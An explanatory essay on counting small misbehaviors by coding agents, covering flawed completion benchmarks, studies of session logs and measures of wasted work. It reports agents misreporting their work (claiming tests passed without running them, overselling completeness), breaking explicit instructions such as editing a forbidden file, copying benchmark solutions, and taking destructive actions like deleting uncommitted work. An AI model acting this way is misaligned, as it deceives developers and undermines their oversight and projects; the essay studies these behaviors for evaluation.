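# Counting the cost of small misbehaviors in coding-agent evaluations

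## What a task-completion score leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself to carry out a programming request. Given a request like "fix the crash in the order export", the agent searches the project, reads the files that look relevant, changes some of them, perhaps runs the project's tests, and ends with a message describing what it did. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs its commands and passes messages between it and the user. Claude Code and Codex are two well-known harnesses. A session is one continuous exchange between a user and a coding agent. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before the next one, which can include dozens of commands.

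People mostly compare coding agents by a task-completion score, the share of benchmark tasks whose final result passes the checks, usually automated tests. AI companies print these scores in their launch announcements, and buyers read them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The score records whether the code works at the end, but not whether the agent ignored instructions, made changes nobody requested, or made false claims of success. Each of these wastes a minute of somebody's time or a few cents, and can happen again an hour later.

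### How a completion benchmark works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for task-completion scores. Each task starts from a repository (a project's files and their history) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and an issue, which is a bug report or change request filed against that project on the hosting site GitHub. The project's developers have already fixed the issue and written tests for the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests used for grading. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and is there to catch changes that break something unrelated. The model gets the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the tests, and it passes a task only if every test passes.

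In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. A model that passes 400 of them scores 80 percent.

The research group Epoch AI runs this benchmark itself and documents the procedure in *SWE-bench Verified*. The harness is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the output, and is reminded how many tokens it has left. (Tokens are the fragments of text providers use to measure and bill a model's work.) The model can run shell commands and edit files. It has no network access, and Epoch deletes all project history later than the issue because it contains the human solution. The prompt forbids changing the tests. When the model submits its work or exceeds a limit of two million uncached tokens, the harness runs the hidden tests on the repository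 as it then stands. Epoch calls each pass through the loop a "turn", but by the definition above the whole run is a single turn, since the user sends only one message.

### Two agents, one score

In an invented example, an online shop's software crashes when it exports orders to a spreadsheet if a customer has no postal code. The developer who maintains the software asks Agent A to fix this and not to change `settings.py`, because another team owns that file. Agent A edits the export code but also adds a default postal code to `settings.py`. In its closing message, it reports that the crash is gone and all tests pass, but its command log contains no test run.

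The developer notices `settings.py` in the list of changed files and tells Agent A to restore it. The agent does, which breaks its fix because the fix relied on the new default. It again reports passing tests without having run any. She runs them herself, gets two failures and pastes the output into the session. The agent then runs the tests and makes them pass by putting the default back into `settings.py`. She repeats the instruction from her first message. The agent restores the file a second time, moves the default into the export code and runs the tests, which pass.

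Agent B gets the same request. It puts the default into the export code straight away, runs the tests and reports the result.

The two repositories are now identical, so any test that passes on one passes on the other, and both agents score 1 on the task. Agent A needed four turns and three corrections, edited a forbidden file twice, and twice reported test results it did not have. Agent B finished in one turn with no corrections, forbidden edits, or unfounded test reports.

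An actual SWE-bench run would favor Agent A even more. No user would send the second message, so the harness would grade the code after the first turn, while the edit to `settings.py` was still in place. The crash was already gone by then, so the hidden tests would pass.

Such faults are common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 recorded sessions and found that the most common problem was breaking an explicit instruction, and the third most common was inaccurate reporting about the work. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, point out that two agents can get the same score even if one worked from a coarse request and the other needed a detailed specification, repeated reminders and a lot of correction. They also found that models with higher completion scores received fewer corrections on average. The score therefore gives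 some indication of how tiresome an agent is to work with, but it cannot distinguish between agents with the same score, such as A and B.

### Low-grade misbehavior

The useful category for what Agent A did is low-grade misbehavior, meaning conduct that departs from what the user asked or meant, or misreports the work, and that wastes effort or reduces trust without lasting damage. Three similar categories are easy to confuse with it.

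A task-completion score leaves out both severe incidents and small misbehaviors. Tang and colleagues extracted 16,118 episodes of misbehavior from their sessions, each running from the agent's act to the user's last reaction to it. About nine in ten did no harm beyond wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven did damage that was hard to reverse, including cases where an agent finalized a release without confirmation or rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. The exact shares are uncertain because the model that labeled severity agreed with human experts on 64 percent of a test sample. Deleting a day of work justifies an investigation even if it happens once, but an ignored instruction that takes a minute to correct matters only through how often it happens and how much harm it does each time, so evaluators need to count these episodes to judge their effect.

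The boundary between the two depends partly on the user. Agent A's edit to `settings.py` caused little trouble because the developer read the list of changed files before passing the code on. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low rate of damage as evidence that the agents are safe, since developers were putting in the work to correct errors before they could spread.

An agent that tries a fix, fails and reports the failure has wasted some time, but it has followed its instructions and told the truth, so its failure is inability rather than misbehavior. In the invented session, the broken fix after the first correction was inability, while the claim that the tests passed was misbehavior. Researchers do not always separate the two in published counts. Tang and colleagues count faulty code as misalignment whenever the developer objected to it, so their totals include cases that the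 definition here excludes.

Developers also rarely give a complete specification at the start. They refine it as they go and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. Suppose the developer had looked at Agent B's work and decided to leave incomplete orders out of the export altogether. The session would have been one turn longer, even though Agent B had done nothing wrong. If every user message counted against the agent, that turn would too. Wu and colleagues avoid this by labeling a message as a correction if it asserts a defect in the work, but not if it adds a new requirement.

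Some cases fit the definition awkwardly because a clearer request would have prevented them. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built a list that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. This falls under the definition because it departs from what the developer meant.

All this uses extra resources in four places. The easiest to see is Agent A's computing, because three more turns mean three more rounds of reading, editing and testing. The harness also resends the conversation to the model at every step, so total token use grows quadratically, as Epoch AI notes. A correction late in a long session thus tends to use more tokens than the same correction early on.

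The developer spent her attention reading changes, running tests, writing three messages and getting back into her other work in between. Later work on the code was little affected because she caught the edit. If she had missed it, the other team would eventually have found an unexplained postal code in its settings. Tests are unlikely to catch that kind of edit, and maintainers do reject patches that pass every test.

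Lost trust is harder to measure because most of its effect comes later, as extra checking. After two unfounded reports from the agent, the developer will probably run the tests herself after every turn, even when the agent has already run them and reported the result correctly. An estimate that counted lost trust and extra checking separately would count the same minutes twice.

### Faulty tests, and the benchmarks of late 2026

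On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of concerns about whether the tests graded the finished code correctly and whether models had seen the answers. Neither concern was about the models' conduct.

Growth in the top scores had slowed, with a rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that the issue never mentioned. One task, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, and a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and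 checked for behavior outside the issue. One issue described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the full 500. If no model could pass those without having seen the answer beforehand, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and the best models were already at 80.9. OpenAI found such prior exposure when it had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for certain tasks, and Google's model could do so given only a task's identification number.

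OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, reports two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Software agents judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 percent. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tests that an incomplete fix could pass, prompts that left out requirements, and prompts that pointed to the wrong behavior. A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 percent of tasks were unsolvable.

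Scores on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain part of that, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

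Ganhotra proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail covering manual review, unstated test requirements and leaked answers. This would help buyers a good deal, particularly with the internal benchmarks that companies now quote and outsiders cannot inspect. But it would not help anyone choose between Agent A and Agent B, because both would still score 1 on a benchmark with flawless tests.

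Newer benchmarks have replaced the discredited ones, and on several of them the best models still score well below the maximum. The table gives the highest scores in two comparisons, one from *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and one from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Highest score listed | Model | Source |
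|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | SWE-2 | Cognition, September 2026 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | GPT-6 Astra | Cognition, September 2026 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Franzen, November 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra | Cognition, September 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Franzen, November 2026 |

FrontierCode, which Cognition also makes, comes closest to measuring conduct. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, to measure whether a maintainer would accept the agent's change. The criteria cover style, the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the change stays within its scope, and a solution that fails a blocking criterion gets zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) argues that most benchmarks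 test how well a model follows a long and careful specification. It quotes a Terminal-Bench prompt that even describes the hidden grader and the speedup required to pass. Real requests are vaguer, and FrontierCode's prompts deliberately leave some requirements for the agent to infer.

A grader of this kind could well have lowered Agent A's score after the first turn for an out-of-scope edit to `settings.py`. After the fourth turn, it would have had no reason to deduct points, because it grades only the finished change and the file was by then back to the other team's version.

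Some leaderboards now publish part of the cost. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists tokens, dollars and running time per task next to its scores. These figures cover the agent's computing, but according to its note on the dollar figure, "infrastructure, engineering, and supervision costs are not the focus of this metric."

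## Finding misbehavior in records of real sessions

Many harnesses log each session, including the user's messages, the agent's replies and often every command and file edit. If an agent edits a file that the user had put off limits, the log may also contain the user's complaint. Messages in which a user corrects or rejects the agent's work, or reports that it failed, are called pushback. Pushback is a convenient starting point for counting misbehavior because the user, who is best placed to judge the work, has already judged it. Two research groups have counted this way, partly from the same sessions, and their rates for command-line agents differ by a factor of nine.

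### From sessions to episodes

Tang and colleagues took their 20,574 sessions from two sources. They collected 14,789 from GitHub, in files saved by SpecStory, a tool that stores chat histories as text inside a project's folder. Some developers publish these files along with their code, and the researchers gathered them from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions came from an early release of a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) present in *SWE-chat*. About 12,200 of the 20,574 sessions took place in an IDE, a code editor with the agent in a side panel. In the rest, the developer typed requests to a command-line agent in a terminal window.

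GPT-5.4, a language model, read each session as a whole, since a complaint in turn eight may only make sense next to an instruction from turn three. To make long sessions fit, the researchers cut the middle out of long agent turns but kept every user message in full. The model was told to write one record for each breakdown in which the agent failed to do what the developer had asked, or failed to understand what the developer evidently meant, and the developer then objected. Each record needed a description, quotations with turn numbers and a confidence rating. Only things that "materially impeded the developer's progress" qualified, and the model was told to risk missing a case rather than include a doubtful one.

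This produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. The researchers read 100 and found that in some the model had criticized conduct the developer had not minded, and in others it had blamed the agent for failures that could not be confirmed from the log. They therefore added a second pass, in which the model received only a record with its quotations and decided whether the quotations supported the claim. The model kept 16,118 records, or 53.9 percent.

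In 35.7 percent of the rejected records, the model flagged the agent for not taking some action, but the log may have omitted the agent's commands and edits. In another 38.8 percent, the model flagged the agent's reading of a request, its initiative or its manner, though the developer showed no sign of displeasure. In 13 percent, the session ended before the agent could finish.

The researchers also tested how much the results depend on the wording of the second pass. When they took the list of typical errors out of the prompt, the share of records that survived the pass rose from 56 to 74 percent. They read 30 of the additional records and found that 27 were false positives. The filter therefore seems to remove mostly false positives, though some of the records it rejected because no command was visible probably described real misbehavior that nobody could prove.

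Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93 percent of them genuine (95 percent confidence interval, 89 to 96). Annotators also checked 30 sessions for anything the pipeline had missed, and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average.

The model's labels for each episode are less reliable. In a sample of 100 episodes, it matched the experts' agreed answer 84 percent of the time on the kind of misbehavior, 72 percent on the cause, and 64 percent on severity. Even the two experts agreed on severity in only 71 percent of cases before they conferred, perhaps because a chat log often does not show what happened to the project afterwards.

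### Seven kinds of misbehavior

The researchers sorted the episodes into seven kinds. Three in ten episodes fall under more than one kind, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| What the agent did | All episodes | IDE | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
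| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did things nobody had requested | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Broken instructions range from small irritations, such as an agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop, to a case in which an agent changed a login service's configuration and destroyed existing user data. In one case of unrequested action, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape, and the agent changed the format, although the developer wanted every slide in landscape. In a case of inaccurate reporting, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete. The agent answered that all ten items were in place, but the developer's next message reported a database error about a missing column.

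Causes are harder to identify from the logs, and in roughly six episodes out of ten it is unclear what went wrong inside the agent. In 36.5 percent of episodes, the label was that the agent failed to follow a clear instruction for no visible reason, which mostly restates the symptom. In another 26.9 percent, the model could not determine a cause. The more informative labels are rarer: the request left a gap that the agent filled wrongly (15.4 percent), the agent acted before looking at enough of the project (11.1 percent), it knowingly did more than the developer had asked (9.5 percent), it lost context from earlier in the session (4.3 percent), or a default habit overrode a stated preference (2.4 percent).

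By the model's labels, 90.50 percent of episodes only wasted effort or reduced trust, and in 8.44 percent the agent changed code or the project in a way that someone could easily undo, typically by breaking a build or introducing an error. The severity labels are too unreliable for the second decimal place to mean much. When the researchers reran the whole procedure on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode was wasted effort or reversible damage. By both models' labels, under 2 percent of episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

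Damage spread further in command-line sessions than in IDE sessions. About 39 percent of damaging command-line episodes affected the wider project or something outside it, such as a live website, compared with about 14 percent in IDE sessions. This fits how people use the two, since command-line agents more often handle deployment and version control. But the agents and tasks also differed, so the terminal itself may not be the cause.

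Only 9.33 percent of episodes end with a visible resolution, because developers who get what they wanted tend to move on without saying so. In 91.5 percent of these resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0 percent. The last figure probably understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an episode generally entered the collection only if the developer objected. An agent that broke something and repaired it before the end of its turn would usually not have been counted.

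Episodes per 100 user turns fell by about 0.8 a month between February 2025 and April 2026, based on the fitted line. Over the same period, broken instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested actions made up a shrinking share. Because the overall rate fell, the growing share does not mean that agents broke more instructions than before.

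The share of broken instructions rises in both IDE and command-line sessions when each is analyzed separately, but the rise in inaccurate reports is not statistically significant in either setting alone. Command-line sessions have a lower rate of episodes and came mostly toward the end of the period, so some of the overall fall in that rate may reflect a shift to the command line. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than obeying constraints and reporting honestly. That is plausible, since tests are easy to score automatically, but session logs don't record how the models were trained.

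### Pushback and user interruptions in SWE-chat

The SWE-chat dataset uses session transcripts recorded by Entire.io, an open-source tool that developers install to keep a history of their work with agents. The tool stores each transcript on a separate branch of the repository, links it to the code that the developer commits (saves to the project's history), and records which lines the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues collect these transcripts from public repositories whose owners have opted in, and remove personal data and credentials. Their September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories and 589 users, with over 229,000 user messages. About 69 percent of the release comes from Claude Code, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

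To find pushback, the researchers had a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, read each user message along with the preceding conversation and label it as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns and interrupted the agent mid-turn in another 4.5 percent, for a total of about half. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Pushback was about equally common whether the agent wrote all the committed code, some of it or none.

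Two human annotators agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94 percent of test cases, so the category is reasonably clear to people. The model matched their final labels in 79 percent of cases. GPT-5.4 matched them in 83 percent but would have cost far more, because labeling each message requires reading the session up to that point.

User interruptions are easier to detect, since the log marks them, but harder to interpret. Of the turns that users interrupted, 14.7 percent stopped just as the agent had finished a plan and was about to carry it out, a step that makes up only 0.1 percent of all the agents' tool calls. A user who stops an agent there may have spotted a misunderstanding, or may have read the plan and thought of something better. Plans are meant to be read before they are carried out, so it would be odd to count every such interruption against the agent.

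### Why the rates differ ninefold

Tang and colleagues found 5.1 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions and 13.2 in IDE sessions. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about 46 of every 100 turns. Different developers can hardly explain the gap between 5.1 and 46, because about 70 percent of the first study's command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, as the second study's sessions did.

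Errors by the small classifier do not account for the whole gap either. If the 100 test messages were typical and all 21 of the classifier's mistakes were false alarms, the true pushback rate would be about 25 percent, still five times the episode rate.

The second pass also explains little of the gap. It kept 53.4 percent of the records from command-line sessions. If it had kept all of them, the rate would have been about 9.6 per 100 turns, which still leaves a nearly fivefold gap, and many of the rejected records involved no pushback. The human ratings of coverage also suggest that the pipeline missed few cases that fit its definition. Most of the difference must come from what the two groups set out to count.

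In SWE-chat, pushback is any message in which the user resists, corrects, redirects or takes over from the agent. A correction can be a change of requirements, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", an example in the classifier's prompt. A developer who writes that has changed their mind, and the agent has done nothing wrong, so the stricter pipeline should record no episode. The prompt also instructs the classifier to lean toward pushback when a doubtful message contains words like "wrong" or "broken", and away from it when the message reads like an ordinary next step.

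Small slips widen the gap further. If a developer writes "no, the other button" and the agent switches to the other button, SWE-chat counts one more turn with pushback, but few people would say the slip materially impeded the developer's progress.

The measured rate of misbehavior also depends on the unit of counting. In the invented session with Agent A, three of the developer's four messages were corrections, a pushback rate of 75 percent. Two of the corrections concerned the same forbidden edit to `settings.py`. The episode method would probably merge those and find two episodes, the edit and the false test reports, or 0.5 per turn. If Agent A had kept putting the default back and the developer had needed six more messages about it, the pushback rate would have risen to 90 percent. The episode rate would have fallen to 0.2, because the six extra turns enlarge the denominator without adding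 an episode. Agent A's episode rate would therefore have improved even though it repeated the forbidden edit. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which builds simulated users from recorded sessions, instead counts the agent actions that a user corrected, objected to or reverted.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research organization Transluce, examines overselling, in which an agent presents its work as more complete or better tested than the log supports. A language model compared the agents' claims with the logs of about 8,600 sessions, whether or not the user had complained. It found overselling in 34.7 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7 percent of Transluce's own. Severe cases made up less than 2 percent in both groups.

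One oversold claim is enough to mark a session, so long sessions are much more likely to be marked. If an agent oversold its work in one turn out of 50, independently each time, about 10 percent of five-turn sessions and about 70 percent of 59-turn sessions would be marked. In the data of Tang and colleagues, the median command-line session has five turns, and one in twenty has about 59 or more. Session length may partly explain why the same judge found six times as much overselling in SWE-chat as at Transluce, although the models, tasks and users probably differed too.

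A pushback or misbehavior rate therefore means little without its definition, filter and denominator. Comparing two agents requires measuring both the same way, preferably on the same tasks and with the same users. Logs of ordinary work do not provide matched tasks or users.

### Is pushback just iteration?

Perhaps most pushback is like the developer's change of plan in the Agent B example, so counting it as a fault would penalize agents for taking part in normal work.

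Against the figure of 45.7 percent, this objection has real force. The definition includes changed requirements. When Baumann and colleagues grouped user messages by topic, pushback was highest, at 74 percent, in two groups, and one of them was work on user interfaces, where people often do not know what they want until they see it on the screen. (The other, debugging of version-control metadata, came mostly from Entire.io's own repository.)

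But changes of mind do not seem to explain most of it. The researchers also had a model classify each session by the user's dominant behavior. Users who changed their goal accounted for 4.6 percent of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code, and 8.0 percent of the others. The largest group were "expert nitpickers", who keep the same goal throughout and correct how the agent carries it out. The classifier agreed with human labels only 69 percent of the time, and users can change one requirement without changing their overall goal. Even so, repeated corrections toward the same goal suggest that the agent fell short more than that the user was exploring.

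The objection applies less to the episodes that Tang and colleagues extracted, because each one had to be tied to something the developer had asked for or evidently meant. In the largest group, 38.3 percent of episodes, the agent broke an instruction the developer had stated. A false report is also false even if the developer's wishes change. The objection applies mainly to the 15.4 percent of episodes that began with an underspecified request, and to some unknown part of the 26.9 percent without an identifiable cause. An agent could have avoided some of those by asking, but in SWE-chat Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only about 3 percent of turns.

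The overselling study avoids the problem because its judge does not rely on complaints. It found that a large minority of public sessions contained a claim the log did not support.

So the pushback rate is best read as a measure of how often users steer their agents, for any reason. The episode rate is much closer to a count of misbehavior, but it covers only misbehavior that the developer objected to and that left enough evidence in the chat to pass the filter.

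### Misbehavior that never reaches the logs

A developer who sees a small bug in the agent's code may fix it without telling the agent. The chat log then contains no complaint, so the bug counts as neither pushback nor an episode. Tang and colleagues point out that this affects some kinds of misbehavior more than others. A developer can fix a minor coding error with a few keystrokes in the editor, but usually has to repeat a rule to make an agent follow it. Faulty code is therefore probably more common, relative to violated instructions, than the table suggests. SWE-chat can detect some silent repairs because it compares the agent's lines with those the developer commits.

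Pushback also can't reveal misbehavior in the last turn of a session, because the user writes nothing after it. In a typical IDE session of three user messages, this excludes a third of the agent's turns. Codex sessions in the collection had a median of one user message, so at least half of them could not contain any pushback, and a ranking of agents by pushback on this data would be biased in Codex's favor.

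SWE-chat also normally misses sessions in which a developer gives up and discards all of the agent's work, because Entire.io ties its transcripts to commits. Baumann and colleagues do not know how often this happens, but they calculated how it would affect the average success rating. A language model had rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, with an average of 73.2. If abandoned sessions made up 10 percent of the true total and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9. At 30 percent, it would be 51.2. The counts of pushback and misbehavior presumably miss some of the most frustrating sessions for the same reason.

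Both datasets also largely leave out private work. They consist of public projects whose developers are early adopters of new tools and chose to publish their logs. Agents might do worse on a company's old, undocumented code, or better on a well-organized internal library. Overselling was much less common in Transluce's own sessions, which come from outside these public collections, so SWE-chat's figures may not apply to everyone, though researchers at an AI organization aren't typical users either.

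Misbehavior is hardest to count when the user never notices it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79 percent of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign of a problem. Only 12 percent had a plainly visible failure, and the rest were mixed. These were general conversations with older models, and most consisted of a single exchange. Among conversations with several user turns, the invisible share dropped to 50 percent. It may well be lower for coding agents, since a program that crashes is hard to overlook, but users can easily miss a false claim to have run the tests or an unexplained edit in a distant file.

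*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), again using ChatGPT conversations, found that how much a user notices also depends on skill. The most skilled users had a failure in 64 percent of their conversations, and the least skilled in 24 percent. Skilled users set harder tasks and questioned the answers, so 59 percent of their failures were visible, compared with 12 percent for the least skilled. If the same holds for coding agents, a low pushback rate can come from a good agent or from inattentive users, and an agent popular with beginners could look better than a stronger one that experts prefer.

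This matters when logs are used to score agents. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page presents the data as a grid that counts each user request as either accepted or pushed back on, depending on the developer's next message. If a developer believes a false test report and asks for the next feature, the grid would count the earlier request as accepted. The lab describes the grid as observational data, not a controlled benchmark, because only one agent answered each request.

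Comparing the two studies of false reporting gives a rough idea of how much developers let pass. Tang and colleagues found about 3,640 episodes of inaccurate reporting, in at most 18 percent of their sessions. That is about half the share of SWE-chat sessions in which Transluce found overselling. The studies used different samples and standards, however. Transluce's judge also counts a claim that the tests pass when the agent never ran them, even if they would have passed. In that case the developer has no failure to complain about, and would have to read the command log to learn that the agent had not run the tests.

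## Counting the agent's wasted work

Wasted work can leave traces in the command log even if the user never complains. The log may show that the agent read a file three times, or that a command failed eight times in the same way. Benchmark harnesses keep these logs for every run. Researchers can therefore measure wasted work without involving a user, although it is hard to decide which work was wasted.

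### Five simple counts

The simplest measures are running time and the number of steps, tokens, failed commands and idle steps. A step is one call to the model plus the commands it triggers (many studies call this a turn).

Step and token counts can reveal when agents repeat work without making progress. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each SWE-bench Verified task four times. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. Agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often in the expensive runs, so at least some of the extra tokens were probably wasted.

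Comparisons across different tasks are less informative, because hard tasks take more work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median solved run with the same model and harness. But *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, in which longer runs were more likely to succeed after they controlled for task difficulty. Gathering context and checking the result were both associated with success, and both use tokens.

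Running time captures slow operations that use few tokens, such as a ten-minute test suite that prints one line. But it also goes up when an agent does useful checking. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, testing, building and automated style checks took 30 to 58 percent of the running time of one model, GLM-5.3, yet running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving the task. Agent A would have looked fast on this measure because it ran no tests, though it reported that they passed.

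Failed commands are sometimes wasted work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes a one-line fix that Claude 4 Sonnet made in a single edit, while GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and failed. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with many different tools, more tool errors were associated with lower success for most models. However, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar error rates in successful and failed tasks on business software, because the agent generally recovered from individual errors. In programming, some failures are deliberate, such as when an agent reproduces a bug with a failing test before fixing it.

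An idle step is one in which the agent neither edits a file nor issues a new command. Counting idle steps helps identify an agent that repeats itself, but the count also includes steps in which the model works out the cause of a bug. More complex detectors also make mistakes. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), a detector for "strategic fixation" fired 1,841 times in 1,080 runs, and a language-model judge rejected 700 of those alarms.

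### Waste and exploration

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates strict waste from detours, because looking in the wrong file is often a reasonable way to find the right one. Strict waste is text or tool use that restates known information, fetches unchanged information again or adds padding. A detour is work that looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. A language model marked both kinds in recorded runs by six models on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Strict waste and detours together made up about 18 percent of output tokens, and detours were the largest part for almost every model.

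To test whether the agent needed the marked text, the researchers deleted it while the agent was working. At each step of a SWE-bench Verified run, a judge removed restatements and padding from Kimi-K3's reasoning, and the model continued from the shortened version. The judge removed 41 percent of the reasoning, and Kimi-K3 solved 89.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 89.0 percent without deletions. With all the reasoning deleted, it solved 73.0 percent. On a second benchmark, removing 46 percent of the reasoning lowered the success rate from 65.0 to 62.3 percent.

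This is good evidence that agents can do without most restatement and padding. It provides little evidence about detours, which the judge left alone because they are often recognizable only later in the run.

The judge also missed some obvious waste. When Zeng and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, the agents kept retrying installations that could no longer succeed. They produced much more output, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge assessed the retries one by one and rated many of them reasonable.

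### Three kinds of repetition

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for repetition, which simple rules can detect. They recorded 1,200 runs on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using four setups. One was Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. The other three ran Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model works through shell commands.

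Fixed rules labeled about 93 percent of the steps by type, such as reading code, editing or running tests, and a language model labeled the rest. Detectors then searched the labeled steps for three behaviors. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most affected setup.

| Behavior | What the detector flags | Tasks affected | Share of task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading code | A read of at least five lines that an earlier read had already returned in full | 64–92% | 5.0–11.4% |
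| Rewriting scripts | A new script that shares at least 60% of its lines with an earlier one | 21–68% | 1.0–9.6% |
| Rerunning tests | Every run but the last of the same tests between two edits to the fix | 50–83% | up to 5.4% |

Together, the three behaviors accounted for 6.9 percent of the average task's cost in Claude Code and 21 to 23 percent in the mini-SWE-agent setups. In one task that Claude Code solved, they accounted for 17 percent of the cost. The agent reread 105 lines that a subagent (a second model it had sent to search the project) had already retrieved. It also wrote four similar test scripts and ran one test eight times with the wrong command, getting the same error each time.

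Some of this repetition comes from the harness. Claude Code's subagents return summaries without the code itself, so the main agent has to read the code again before changing it. This accounts for half of Claude Code's flagged rereads. Claude Code also tells the model not to create unnecessary files, which helps explain why it rewrote scripts much less often.

The rules also flag useful work. In one mini-SWE-agent run, an edit failed without an error message. The agent reread the function, saw that nothing had changed and made the edit another way. The detector flagged the reread because it returned the same lines as an earlier read, even though the reread showed the agent that the edit had failed. If the edit had worked, the lines would have been different and the detector presumably wouldn't have flagged the reread.

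Repeated tests, too, are only sometimes wasted work. MiniMax-M3 once ran the same test eight times with different output filters because it could not see the cause of an error, and Hu and colleagues concede that such reruns can be reasonable. In another task, Sonnet 4.6 could not decide whether it was allowed to update an outdated test. It ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without changing the fix, until it ran out of steps and failed.

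### What the remedies saved

The researchers then tried three remedies on 200 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. They repeated the untreated runs three times to estimate how much costs vary by chance, and called a change in cost robust only if it clearly exceeded that variation.

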